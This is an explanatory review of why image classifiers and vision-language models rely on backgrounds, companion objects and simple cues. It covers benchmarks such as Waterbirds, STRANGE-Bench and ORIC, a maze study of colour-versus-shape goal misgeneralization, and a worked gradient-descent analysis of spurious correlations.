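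Pasting could explain the fall if distant objects happened to be smaller, nearer the edge or more roughly cut. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 such properties and found that they hardly varied with distance. When they used a statistical model to adjust for position, size and the general difficulty of each background and cut-out object, the average fall shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained in all 35 classifiers. About a third of the original fall may have arisen because some objects were hard to recognise anyway. In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, adjusting for visible seams around the object made almost no difference.

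The scale itself is a more serious problem. Eight of the ten classifiers used to build it were among the 35 models tested, so the result could be partly circular. But 21 models from families not used to build the scale also lost an average of 13.3 points. The decline was similar on scales built from three other networks that had been pretrained without labels.

Bersch and colleagues also tried two other reasonable definitions of distance, one based on WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and one based on how alike photographs of two classes look. With both, accuracy fell at first but rose again for the most distant pairs. "Less related" in their main result therefore refers only to the properties that classifiers use to tell classes apart. This may not match a person's sense of what belongs where, which they did not test.

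The decline is also an average over scenes. As the objects became more distant, accuracy fell or stayed level for 184 of the 260 backgrounds and rose for the other 76. The decline came mainly from natural scenes, while accuracy rose more often for roads, rooms and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that this may be because people put all sorts of things in a room, which makes it a weaker clue to what objects to expect than a field or the sea.

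### Object evidence that doesn't reach the answer

A wrong answer on a strange background might mean that the model never detected the object, or that it detected the object but the background outweighed it. Bersch and colleagues could partly distinguish these cases in a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. It divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. The patches exchange information at every layer. An extra list, the CLS token, belongs to no patch and gathers information from all of them. The network bases its answer on this token alone.

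The numbers for a patch have the same form as those in the CLS token, so researchers can apply the network's final classification step to a single patch and see which class it favours. This technique is called the logit lens. Bersch and colleagues used it on all 196 patches in each of 75,000 pasted pictures. They called a picture "found but lost" if the network's answer was wrong even though at least 20 patches favoured the right class.

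| Outcome | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.2% |
| Wrong answer, at least 20 patches favour the object | 14.1% |
| Wrong answer, fewer than 20 patches favour the object | 28.7% |

So in about a third of its errors, the network had substantial evidence of the object but still gave another answer. In 98.7% of these errors, the right class was among the network's top five answers, typically in second place.

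When the network's answer was correct and clearly supported, evidence for the object spread through the grid from layer to layer until an average of 142 patches supported the object's class. The objects covered only about a tenth of each picture, so most of those patches contained background and had picked up the evidence from elsewhere. In the found-but-lost pictures, the spread stopped at about 54 patches. At the last layer, the evidence in the patches was still growing, but the CLS token moved away from the object's class.

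Bersch and colleagues tested whether the lost evidence was usable by writing a rule that sometimes replaces the network's first answer with its second. It does this when the two scores are close, the two classes are far apart on the distance scale, and the patches that support the second answer form a tighter cluster, as patches around a real object would. The rule corrected 4,705 errors and made 456 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. But they had chosen its thresholds using the same pictures. With those thresholds unchanged, the gain in four other transformers was only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

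Most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds were pictures in which few patches ever favoured the object. Found-but-lost errors became only modestly more common as the distance grew, so they aren't the main reason accuracy falls. The logit lens also shows what information is present in a patch, but not why the CLS token failed to use it. Still, the found-but-lost pictures show that a background error doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned nothing about the object, so a network that answers "seashore" may have learned to detect sheep reasonably well.

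### Unusual companions

Scenery is only part of an object's surroundings. Cows often appear with other farm animals and seldom with clocks, and a model can use such companions as cues in the same way as grass. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested this in five families of models. They measured how strongly two kinds of object go together by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

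NPMI(i, j) = ln[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of photographs that contain object i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both i and j. The fraction inside the upper logarithm is how often the two objects appear together divided by how often they would if they were independent. Dividing by −ln p(i, j) keeps the result between −1 and 1, so that common and rare objects are comparable.

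Suppose that among 1,000 photographs, 100 contain sheep and 100 contain dogs. If the two appeared independently, we would expect 10 photographs to contain both, which gives an NPMI of 0. If 40 contain both, the NPMI is ln 4 / (−ln 0.04), or about 0.43. If only one contains both, it is about −0.33. A pair that never appears together has an NPMI of −1.

Gairola and colleagues calculated these scores for the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that researchers commonly use to train and test detectors. A toaster has a high score with a microwave and a low one with a car, and it never appears with a giraffe. For each kind of object, they then compared a model's results on two sets of test photographs, one showing it with objects from the top fifth of its scores and the other with objects from the bottom fifth.

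The listed gaps range from 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. The smallest was for a version of Co-DINO, a detector trained for a fixed list of objects, and the largest was for OpenCLIP, a publicly available counterpart of CLIP. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever object a text names, had a gap of 6.3 points, and DINOv3, a network that first learns from unlabelled pictures, had a gap of 8.6. The models have different tasks and scores, so these gaps can't be used to rank the model families.

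The two sets contain different photographs, which may differ in more than their companion objects. Gairola and colleagues repeated the comparison for several of the models, using NPMI scores from another collection, Objects365. The gaps remained but shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, so their size depends partly on which collection is used to define "typical".

STRANGE-Bench is a collection of 5,523 artificial scenes, made with an image generator to allow tighter control and to include pairs that nobody photographs. Each scene has one main object and zero to five companions, which are either all typical or all atypical. In the scenes without companions, only the background varies. These scenes are the closest to a sheep on a beach, and most of the gaps there are small.

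| Model | Gap with no companions | Gap with four companions |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Grounding DINO, not trained further on COCO | −0.1 | 3.7 |
| DINOv3, all layers trained on COCO | −0.7 | 40.6 |
| DINOv3, only the last layer trained on COCO | 10.8 | 37.2 |

A negative gap means that the model did slightly better in the atypical scenes. The fully trained DINOv3 network handled single objects on unusual backgrounds without difficulty, but with four unusual companions its F1 score fell from 88.6 to 48.0. F1 combines the share of the objects present that the model identifies with the share of its predictions that are correct, so a low score can come from missing objects, predicting objects that aren't there, or both. Only the version of DINOv3 with a single trained layer had a large gap from scenery alone, so STRANGE-Bench is mainly evidence about the effect of companions.

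Models might miss objects in strange combinations because the image generator drew them badly. Gairola and colleagues checked this by asking people to name everything they could identify in 200 scenes from an earlier version of the collection. People named the main object in 98.3% of the scenes without companion objects and in 97.3% of those that combined objects never found together in COCO. The fully trained DINOv3 network fell from 98.0% to 67.0%, so poor drawing can't explain most of the drop.

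### More data, larger models and unusual training pictures

More training data didn't narrow the gap in STRANGE-Bench, even though billions of web photographs must include some sheep on beaches. The average gap rose from 10.8 points for CLIP, which learned from about 400 million captioned pictures, to 14.7 for an OpenCLIP model of the same size that learned from about two billion. Across three generations of DINO, whose training sets grew from about a million pictures to 1.7 billion, it rose from 19.3 to 21.5 and then 23.9. The generations of DINO also differ in how they were trained, so the increase may not be due to data alone.

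Among models trained on the same data, the larger ones had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 16.5 points in the smallest OpenCLIP model to 11.0 in the largest, and from 28.1 to 19.8 among DINOv3 models. Additional web photographs probably show objects against their usual backgrounds far more often than against unusual ones, while a larger network may be better at extracting the object itself. Gairola and colleagues measured the gaps but did not test this explanation.

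They also tried changing the combinations directly. Some training methods already cut objects out of one picture and paste them into another, choosing the objects without regard to what is there. Their method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, favours objects that don't belong. It takes the largest object in a training picture, a, and chooses an object j to paste in with a probability proportional to

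exp(3.5 × (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2)

An object that never appears with *a* in COCO is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one whose NPMI with *a* is 0.2. In the last part of training, the method also adds some generated scenes with unusual combinations.

With the fully trained DINOv3 network, this reduced the average gap on STRANGE-Bench from 22.2 points to −0.8. Most of the reduction came from pasting in general, since X-Paste, an existing method that chooses the objects evenly, had already reduced the gap to −0.7. The unusual choices helped more with a simpler pasting method, reducing the gap from 4.3 to 1.2.

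The gap shrank much less on real photographs. On COCO, it fell from 5.5 points to 3.9 with the new method and 4.1 with X-Paste alone. On photographs from Objects365, with "typical" defined by that collection, it fell from 7.9 to 7.7. The training scenes and the STRANGE-Bench test scenes came from the same image generator. Gairola and colleagues found that the advantage over ordinary pasting held for classes absent from the generated training scenes, and with a second, closely related generator, but neither check shows that the method works as well on real photographs.

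Removing the accompanying objects did not work as well as varying them. In a separate run, Gairola and colleagues took training pictures with two kinds of object, painted one out and kept the label of the other. The gap on STRANGE-Bench fell only from 20.0 to 18.2, and on COCO it widened slightly. Training this way adds examples of objects on their own, but still none of objects in unusual combinations.

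### Models that answer questions about pictures

Most people who use a model to identify something in a photograph now use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested 18 of these models with yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. The questions covered both halves of the sheep failure. Some were about an object that was there but didn't fit the scene, like a sheep on a beach, and others were about an object that fitted but was absent, like the sheep that Azure reported on empty hills. In one example, they used a rural photograph with a cow in it and asked whether there was a sheep.

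To find objects that didn't fit the scene, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a COCO photograph, without the picture, and asked whether each smaller object was likely to be there. If GPT-5 answered no, they wrote a question about that object. To choose plausible absent objects, they used CLIP to find a similar photograph, then took the absent objects that CLIP matched to it most strongly. This produced 1,000 questions of each kind.

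GPT-5 correctly said yes for 71% of the objects that were present and no for 89% of those that were absent. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 75% and 85%. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro was right about 92% of the present objects but only 55% of the absent ones, so it missed few objects but reported many that weren't there.

Some of the misses are due to object size rather than context, because the method selects the smaller objects in each picture, and small objects are hard to recognise in any scene. Li and colleagues therefore compared these objects with objects of similar size in POPE, an older set of questions in which the objects usually suit the scene.

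| GPT-5's success in finding objects that are present | POPE | ORIC |
|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 78% | 68% |
| Medium objects | 88% | 72% |
| Large objects | 94% | 84% |

GPT-5 did worse on the unexpected objects at every size, by 10 to 17 points. The two columns contain different objects, so context may not account for the whole gap. The questions about objects that were present also included only ones GPT-5 had guessed wrong without the picture, which biases the test against GPT-5 in particular.

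A smaller trial gave a more dramatic result. Li and colleagues took 50 POPE questions and changed the object in each question but kept the photograph. GPT-5's score fell from perfect to about 61, where random answers would score about 50. They attribute the fall purely to context because the photographs were identical, but the objects in the questions were different. In one pair, a question about a baseball bat at a baseball game became a question about a vehicle. The trial shows that hard cases exist, but it can't show how common they are, because it had only 50 questions and people had picked the new objects for their difficulty.

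Removing the background can help one vision-language model recognize objects and hurt another. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, asked two models to name an object from eight choices, first in its normal scene and then with everything else greyed out. Without the scene, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL3.5's fell from 91% to 76%.

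The answer choices may have helped InternVL3.5 in the full scenes. The seven wrong answers were objects typical of other kinds of scene, so a model that recognised a kitchen could rule out most of them without finding the object. LLaVA 1.5 recognised the scenes equally well, naming the right one 96% of the time, but identified objects less accurately when the background was shown. Other objects in the picture may have interfered. The test measures how much ordinary surroundings help or hurt a model, not how well it performs with unusual ones.

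*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score on ContraSense, a set of generated pictures designed to contradict common sense. The best commercial model tested was right about 60% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The pictures include a boat in a bathroom, but also a black banana and a burning ice cube, and the questions cover colour, number and position as well as what the object is. A model can name every object correctly and still lose marks, so the 60% doesn't measure how often models recognise objects in odd places.

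### What this means for the sheep on the beach

Tests of trained models mostly found a weaker dependence on the background than that of the green rule, which would miss every sheep on a beach. Across the two sets of questions, GPT-5 recognised 94% of large objects in familiar surroundings and 84% in unfamiliar ones. It made more than twice as many mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings, which matters a great deal if someone relies on it, but it still recognised most of the objects.

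The STRANGE-Bench scenes with a single object are the closest of these tests to the beach photograph, and COCO's 80 kinds of object include sheep and cows. On unusual backgrounds, Grounding DINO scored 95.0 and the fully trained DINOv3 network 92.0, almost the same as on usual ones. Either model would probably recognize a large, clearly visible sheep alone on sand. But the scores pool all the kinds of object and all the backgrounds, and the insect backgrounds that lowered accuracy in ImageNet-9 show that an average can include a few combinations that fail half the time.

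These results are only indirect evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The most recent leading model with a detailed score here is GPT-5, from August 2025, and its score covers many kinds of object in many settings, with no separate figure for sheep. The other half of the failure is reporting a sheep that isn't there. When asked about absent objects that Li and colleagues had chosen to suit the scene, GPT-5 wrongly said yes 11% of the time.

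## Which cue a network learns when two cues fit the labels

Ordinary photographs contain many overlapping cues, so tests of a finished model can't easily show why training favoured one of them. To find out, researchers build training sets in which they know what the cues are and how often each one agrees with the label. In a very simple example from Geirhos and colleagues, which used images of stars and moons, shape and position both fitted every training label, and the network used position.

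The design of that network probably explains the result. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can separate the classes with a single weighted sum, using positive weights in the top right and bottom left, where the stars were, and negative weights in the other two corners. To use shape, the network would have to recognise an outline wherever it appeared, which takes a more complicated calculation.

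### Birds pasted onto land and water

The Waterbirds dataset is the closest controlled version of the sheep example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it from a collection of bird photographs with the exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird", then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have a matching background.

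| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The training set has only 56 pictures of a waterbird in a forest, the counterpart of a sheep on a beach. The test set has as many birds of each kind on land as on water, so that there are enough pictures of the rare combinations for a reliable measurement. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their shares of the training set when they calculate average accuracy. A rule that used only the background would then score 95% on average and zero on the worst group, the same as the green rule.

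They took a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds.

| Training | Average accuracy, new pictures | Worst group, training pictures | Worst group, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, continued until the network fitted the training set | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

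After ordinary training, the network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It still misclassified 40% of the new pictures in the group where it did worst. It had probably memorised many of the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for other birds.

The run that stopped early used the same settings, so it roughly shows an earlier stage of the same training. At that stage, the network's scores were close to the background rule's. It had learned to use the background long before it fitted the exceptions.

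Later papers report higher worst-group accuracy for ordinary training. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found 74.9% with the same type of network, averaged over five runs. *A²* (2026), a paper on locating objects in pictures, lists 72.6%, with the same 97.3% average accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Choices such as the learning rate and when to stop training probably account for much of the difference, so the 60% is probably not a fixed property of the network.

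Roder and Schweighofer also removed all 240 mismatched pictures from the training set, which made the correlation perfect. Worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%, and accuracy on the whole test set was 68.4%. A network that used only the background would have scored 50% on the whole test set, because half the test birds have the wrong background. The network therefore made some use of the bird, even though the background predicted the training labels just as well. This may be because it had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird.

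*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested the two cues separately in a trained classifier, using 1,000 of the test pictures. With only the background visible, the classifier was right for 91% and 97% of the birds in the two matching groups but only 30% and 35% in the two mismatched ones. With only the bird visible, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, while accuracy in the matching groups fell from about 98% to 89%. The background therefore raised accuracy on the common combinations and lowered it on the rare ones. The separation was approximate because the outlines came from the classifier's own processing of the picture.

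Stronger pretrained networks depend less on the background. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compared six pretrained networks on a variant of Waterbirds. The paper's repair method beat ordinary training by 42.5 points with the weakest network and by 13.9 with the strongest, and the gap shrank only because ordinary training improved.

The same paper tested CLIP without training it on the birds. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The larger of two versions had a worst-group accuracy of 83.5% when the descriptions referred to species and 34.5% when they referred to habitats. The network and the pictures were the same in both tests, so the wording alone changed how much the background mattered.

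### Digits stacked on vehicles

Waterbirds shows that networks use the background but not why, because a forest differs from a bird in size, colour, detail and much else. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* compared two cues chosen because one is simpler than the other. Each of its 50,000 training images stacked a handwritten digit with a small colour photograph of a vehicle, so that every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck.

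Researchers tested four standard image networks on images with a digit in one half and a vehicle in the other, where either half was enough to predict the label. To find out which half a trained network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image picked at random. The replaced half still looked normal but no longer carried any information about the label. Replacing the vehicles had no effect on the networks' answers, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

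The networks could have learned something about the vehicles. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone. But the networks could reach 100% using the digits, so the two cues weren't quite equal in practice. A network might favour the digits partly because they were more reliable.

The paper's artificial data rule out this explanation. In one experiment, each example had one simple threshold cue and 249 complex banded cues, all of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple cue. When the researchers removed the simple cue from such data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex cues and reached 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the simplest cue had five bands and the others had seven. The networks used the five-band cue, so they can favor a cue that isn't simple in itself if the other cues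 are more complex.

Other studies found similar results with stacked images. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used ten digits and ten kinds of object, and its network again relied mainly on the digits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) repeated the two-class version with a small fully connected network. That network got nearly every answer wrong when the digits were swapped for those of the other class, but swapping the vehicles made no difference.

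Yunis then trained a series of new networks on the same images. After each round, Yunis found the three input directions that each layer responded to most strongly and prevented all later networks from using them. In the first network, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like digit detectors. Later networks began to rely on the vehicles, and swapping the vehicles eventually made more than 70% of their answers wrong. Training error was close to zero in every round, so the images allowed several good solutions based on different cues. Ordinary training had reached the one based on digits.

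### Colour, size and a single pixel

Scimeca and colleagues investigated whether networks rank cues in a consistent order. They trained networks on symbols, such as triangles, squares and ellipses, whose colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the same class, then tested them on every combination of these features. With three classes, the predictions of a network that relied entirely on colour would match the colour label every time and each of the other labels a third of the time.

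Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. All three relied on colour by far the most, and their predictions matched it close to 100% of the time. The fully connected network and the transformer almost completely ignored the other cues, while the convolutional network also used size, then shape, then orientation. The order hardly changed over ten training runs with different random starting weights. When colour was not among the competing cues, the networks relied most on size.

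Photographs of faces gave a less extreme result. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of these competing cues accounted for all of the networks' correct answers. The networks probably also used another cue that nobody had labelled.

Networks don't always learn the colour cue, and a shortcut can even be a shape. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) looked for patterns that were enough for a network to recognise a class, at levels of detail from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. Some of these shortcuts were textures and others were shapes, depending on which pattern made the classes in the dataset easiest to separate.

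A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, altered one pixel in every training picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing the same pixel to the same colour throughout each class. A ResNet-18 trained on the original pictures classified 94.0% of new ones correctly. When trained on the altered pictures, it classified only 15.6% of new, unaltered ones correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. The objects were still recognisable, since a network trained on the original pictures classified 99.5% of the altered versions correctly.

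For each class, Wu and colleagues had searched for the pixel and colour that would differ most strongly and consistently from the original pictures. The pixel was tiny, but it gave a strong signal in the same place every time. A ResNet-18 that had already learned to recognise the objects also came to depend on the pixel when the researchers trained it further on the altered pictures.

### Separating predictivity from availability

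These experiments mostly use cues that differ in several ways at once. A digit, for example, is simpler than a car and also has clearer contrast between light and dark. Hermann and colleagues created artificial data in which they could make a cue stronger without changing its complexity or how well it predicted the label.

Each example starts with a label, y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers, one for each cue. The number z_c belongs to the core cue, which the designer wants the network to use, and z_s belongs to the shortcut. The sign of each number suggests a label. A cue's predictivity is the probability that this suggestion is right:

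ρᵢ = Pr(y = sign(zᵢ))

The network receives a list of 100 numbers made from the two cues:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of equal length, and α_s and α_c set the strength of each cue. Raising α_s increases the shortcut's availability by making it a bigger part of the input, but doesn't make it more reliable. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by passing a cue through several layers of a random network, which makes the cue harder to recover.

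The shortcut carries some information about the label, so using it is not in itself a mistake. In a typical setting, the core cue has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, and z_c and z_s have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The best possible rule then gives z_c about two and a half times as much weight as z_s, whatever the values of α. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as how much more the network relies on the shortcut, relative to the core cue, than the best rule does.

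When the two cues were equally predictive, networks favoured the stronger one. If the shortcut was strong enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. This bias towards strong cues was larger in deeper networks and much smaller in networks without the nonlinear step between layers, so it isn't common to every model that learns by gradient descent.

Size had a similar effect in pictures. In the circle-and-square images, a ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape was larger. When the shapes differed enough in size, it relied more on the larger shape's colour even if the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better.

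Hermann and colleagues then selected training pictures from Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 99%, and varied the predictivity of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would have under the best rule. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour each improved accuracy on these pictures, so the background's size and colour are part of the reason networks rely on it. These results are the most direct evidence on why a network might rely on the meadow rather than the sheep.

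### Cues that are sometimes wrong

In a real collection, some sheep would stand on sand or rock, so it matters how quickly a network's dependence on a cue weakens as exceptions become more common. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by laying a faint texture over CIFAR-10 photographs. Each class had its own texture, and they varied how often a photograph had its own class's texture. They then tested the networks on photographs with a different class's texture. The figures below are averages for a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18.

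| Training photographs with the matching texture | Answers that named the object | Answers that named the texture's class |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

At 50%, the texture was wrong for half the training photographs and the object was always right, yet the networks followed the texture more than three times as often as the object. They never learned to recognise the objects well, though, and named the object in only 30.5% of the test photographs even when the texture carried no information. Networks that had more training or recognised the objects better might depend less on an unreliable texture.

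Networks that started with an uninformative texture soon came to rely on texture once it became predictive. Park and colleagues took the networks from the 10% condition and trained them further on photographs whose textures were highly predictive. After one pass through these photographs, 82.7% of the answers followed the texture, and after 48 passes all of them did. The pretrained ResNet-18 in the one-pixel experiment changed in the same way.

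The type of network also matters. In a similar experiment with textured digits, where the texture matched the digit perfectly in the first stage of training, a small convolutional network classified the digit correctly in 3% of the pictures where the two conflicted. A small network that used attention, the mechanism in transformers, did so in 48%. But attention does not always prevent reliance on texture. In another of the paper's experiments, with four shapes and four textures, a small vision transformer classified 94% of conflicting pictures by texture.

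To measure how much a competing cue delays learning, Qiu and colleagues recorded how long a small network took to learn the harder of two patterns in their artificial strings of +1s and −1s. Increasing the correlation between the easier pattern and the label made little difference up to a point, after which the learning time rose sharply. An easy pattern caused the longest delays, but even one almost as complex as the harder pattern slowed learning. Networks that learned the harder pattern still encoded the easier one internally.

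In those experiments, the network had unlimited fresh examples. With a limited set, it may memorise the remaining exceptions before it has learned the harder cue, which can turn the delay into a lasting failure. The Waterbirds results fit this account. The network correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but made many errors on new mismatched birds.

### A preference that changed with the random seed

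A network's preference is easy to misread, as a maze experiment on colour and shape shows. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line. When the researchers replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, the agents usually went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned colour and ignored shape.

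Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to test this explanation. They trained the first 100 in the same way but with different random seeds, the numbers that determine each agent's starting weights and training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the researchers offered a green line instead of a red one, many of the same agents preferred the line.

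The way a computer stores colour explains why those agents seemed to rely on shape. Pure yellow has full intensity in the red and green channels and none in the blue, so an agent can find a yellow line with either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses the green channel can detect a green line but not a red one, so it may go to the green line without having learned anything about lines.

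To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to a red line. The colour channel was therefore important, but other differences between the agents also mattered.

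Some agents behaved unlike nearly all the others. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze competently.

These results are compatible with the stable ranking that Scimeca and colleagues found, because networks can rely on colour rather than shape in nearly every run even if the particular colour channel varies between runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that pure colours are rare in real images, and that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn anything more general. The study also bears only indirectly on image classifiers, since agents choose actions rather than assign labels. Still, two classifiers that both use "green ground" might detect it in different ways and fail on different photographs.

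### Which meanings of "easy" fit the experiments

The band experiments are good evidence that simplicity matters, since the networks did not use perfectly predictive cues whenever a simpler one was present. Hermann and colleagues showed that strength matters too. When they made one cue stronger than another of the same form, the networks relied more on the stronger cue, which the complexity of the rule alone cannot explain.

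A cue is often strong because it covers much of the picture, but the single pixel shows that a small cue can also be strong if it stands out in the same way every time. Colour is often both simple and strong, so we can't tell from Scimeca and colleagues' experiments which advantage led the networks to learn it.

The Waterbirds run that stopped early suggests that networks also tend to rely on the cues they learn early. But early learning is better seen as a result of a cue's simplicity and strength than as a separate cause.

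Grass has a clear advantage in simplicity and strength, but the experiments can't show how large that advantage is in photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers demonstrate simplicity bias on partly artificial images because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The cues occupy separate halves of a stacked image, whereas in a photograph the ground affects the light on the animal, long grass hides its legs, and "grass" is itself a mixture of colour, texture and position.

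Pasting also introduces regularities that photographs may lack. For example, the birds in Waterbirds tend to be near the centre of the picture. *A²* reports that a small DINOv2 network had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% when it received only the centre of each picture, and 32.4% when it received randomly chosen parts. The same centre crop might remove a sheep near the edge of a beach photograph.

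The researchers also set the strength of each correlation, usually at 95% or 100%, which may be stronger than in ordinary photographs. The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs still recognised more than half the objects on random backgrounds, while networks trained on stacked images ignored the vehicles completely. Experiments with planted cues can show which properties give a cue an advantage, but estimating how often a photograph classifier fails requires testing it on photographs.

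## Why gradient descent learns the easier cue first

Networks in the planted-cue experiments favoured strong, simple cues, and the mathematics of gradient descent gives a reason. The smallest model that shows the effect is logistic regression with two inputs. Let the label be +1 for a photograph with a sheep and −1 for one without. The first input registers the animal and equals +1 or −1. The second registers the colour of the ground and equals +3 for green and −3 for anything else, a larger number because a meadow gives a stronger signal in the pixels. The score is

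z = w₁ × (animal) + w₂ × (colour)

and both weights start at zero.

Suppose first that both inputs always match the label. Each photograph changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the input. A sheep on grass therefore changes the colour weight three times as much as the animal weight. A photograph with neither sheep nor grass changes the weights by the same amounts, because the error and both inputs change sign together. Every step moves the weights in the direction (1, 3), so at any later time the animal weight is c and the colour weight is 3c, for some positive number c.

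The margin on a sheep in a meadow is then c + 3 × 3c = 10c, and colour supplies nine tenths of it. For a sheep on a beach, the animal input is +1 and the colour input is −3, so the score is c − 9c = −8c and the classifier outputs "no sheep" at every stage of training. The colour input is three times as large as the animal input but contributes nine times as much to the score, because its weight also grows three times as fast.

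More training makes this worse. When the classifier gives meadow sheep a probability of 0.99, c is 0.46 and a beach sheep gets 0.025. By the time meadow sheep reach 0.999, the training loss has fallen tenfold, but the beach sheep's probability has dropped to 0.004.

### When colour is wrong 5% of the time

Now suppose colour disagrees with the label in 5% of the photographs, while the animal input still always matches. Every error starts at size 0.5, so the average push on the animal weight is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The minority photographs push the colour weight in the opposite direction from the rest, so its average push is 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35. After one step, colour contributes 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 to the size of the score for every 0.5 from the animal, and the score has the wrong sign for every minority photograph.

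*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies this first step as the point where gradient descent learns the spurious correlation. For a colour cue of size B that agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the step changes the colour weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B. The change is zero when p is one half and grows linearly as p increases. In the model with B = 3, the minority photographs are misclassified after this step whenever 9(2p − 1) is greater than 1, which happens when colour matches the label in more than about 56% of the examples.

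Fazla and Hashemi (2026) give a condition of the same form for a very wide network in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. If the shortcut's strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the intended cue's strength, there is an early period when the expected loss is below 0.693, the loss from guessing, for every majority example and above it for every minority example. They deliberately leave "strength" undefined, so nobody can check the condition directly on photographs. They also tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on Waterbirds. On images of landbirds on land, its score for the background alone levelled off much sooner than its score for the bird alone.

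In the two-cue model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and all the photographs in every step, the minority margin falls for about 30 steps, to roughly −1.8. The classifier then gives a sheep on a beach a probability of about 0.14 of being a sheep. The errors on the majority photographs have shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.06, so the push towards colour has nearly gone. The errors on the minority photographs have grown to about 0.86 and begin to raise the minority margin again. But these photographs make up only 5% of the average, and their margin doesn't become positive until about step 230.

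### A limit that training hardly reaches

If training went on forever, this model would ignore colour. The animal input alone classifies every training photograph correctly, so the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the inputs gets every label right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for such data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss turns the weights towards the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Errors shrink exponentially as margins grow, so late in training nearly all the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and those examples determine the final direction of the weights.

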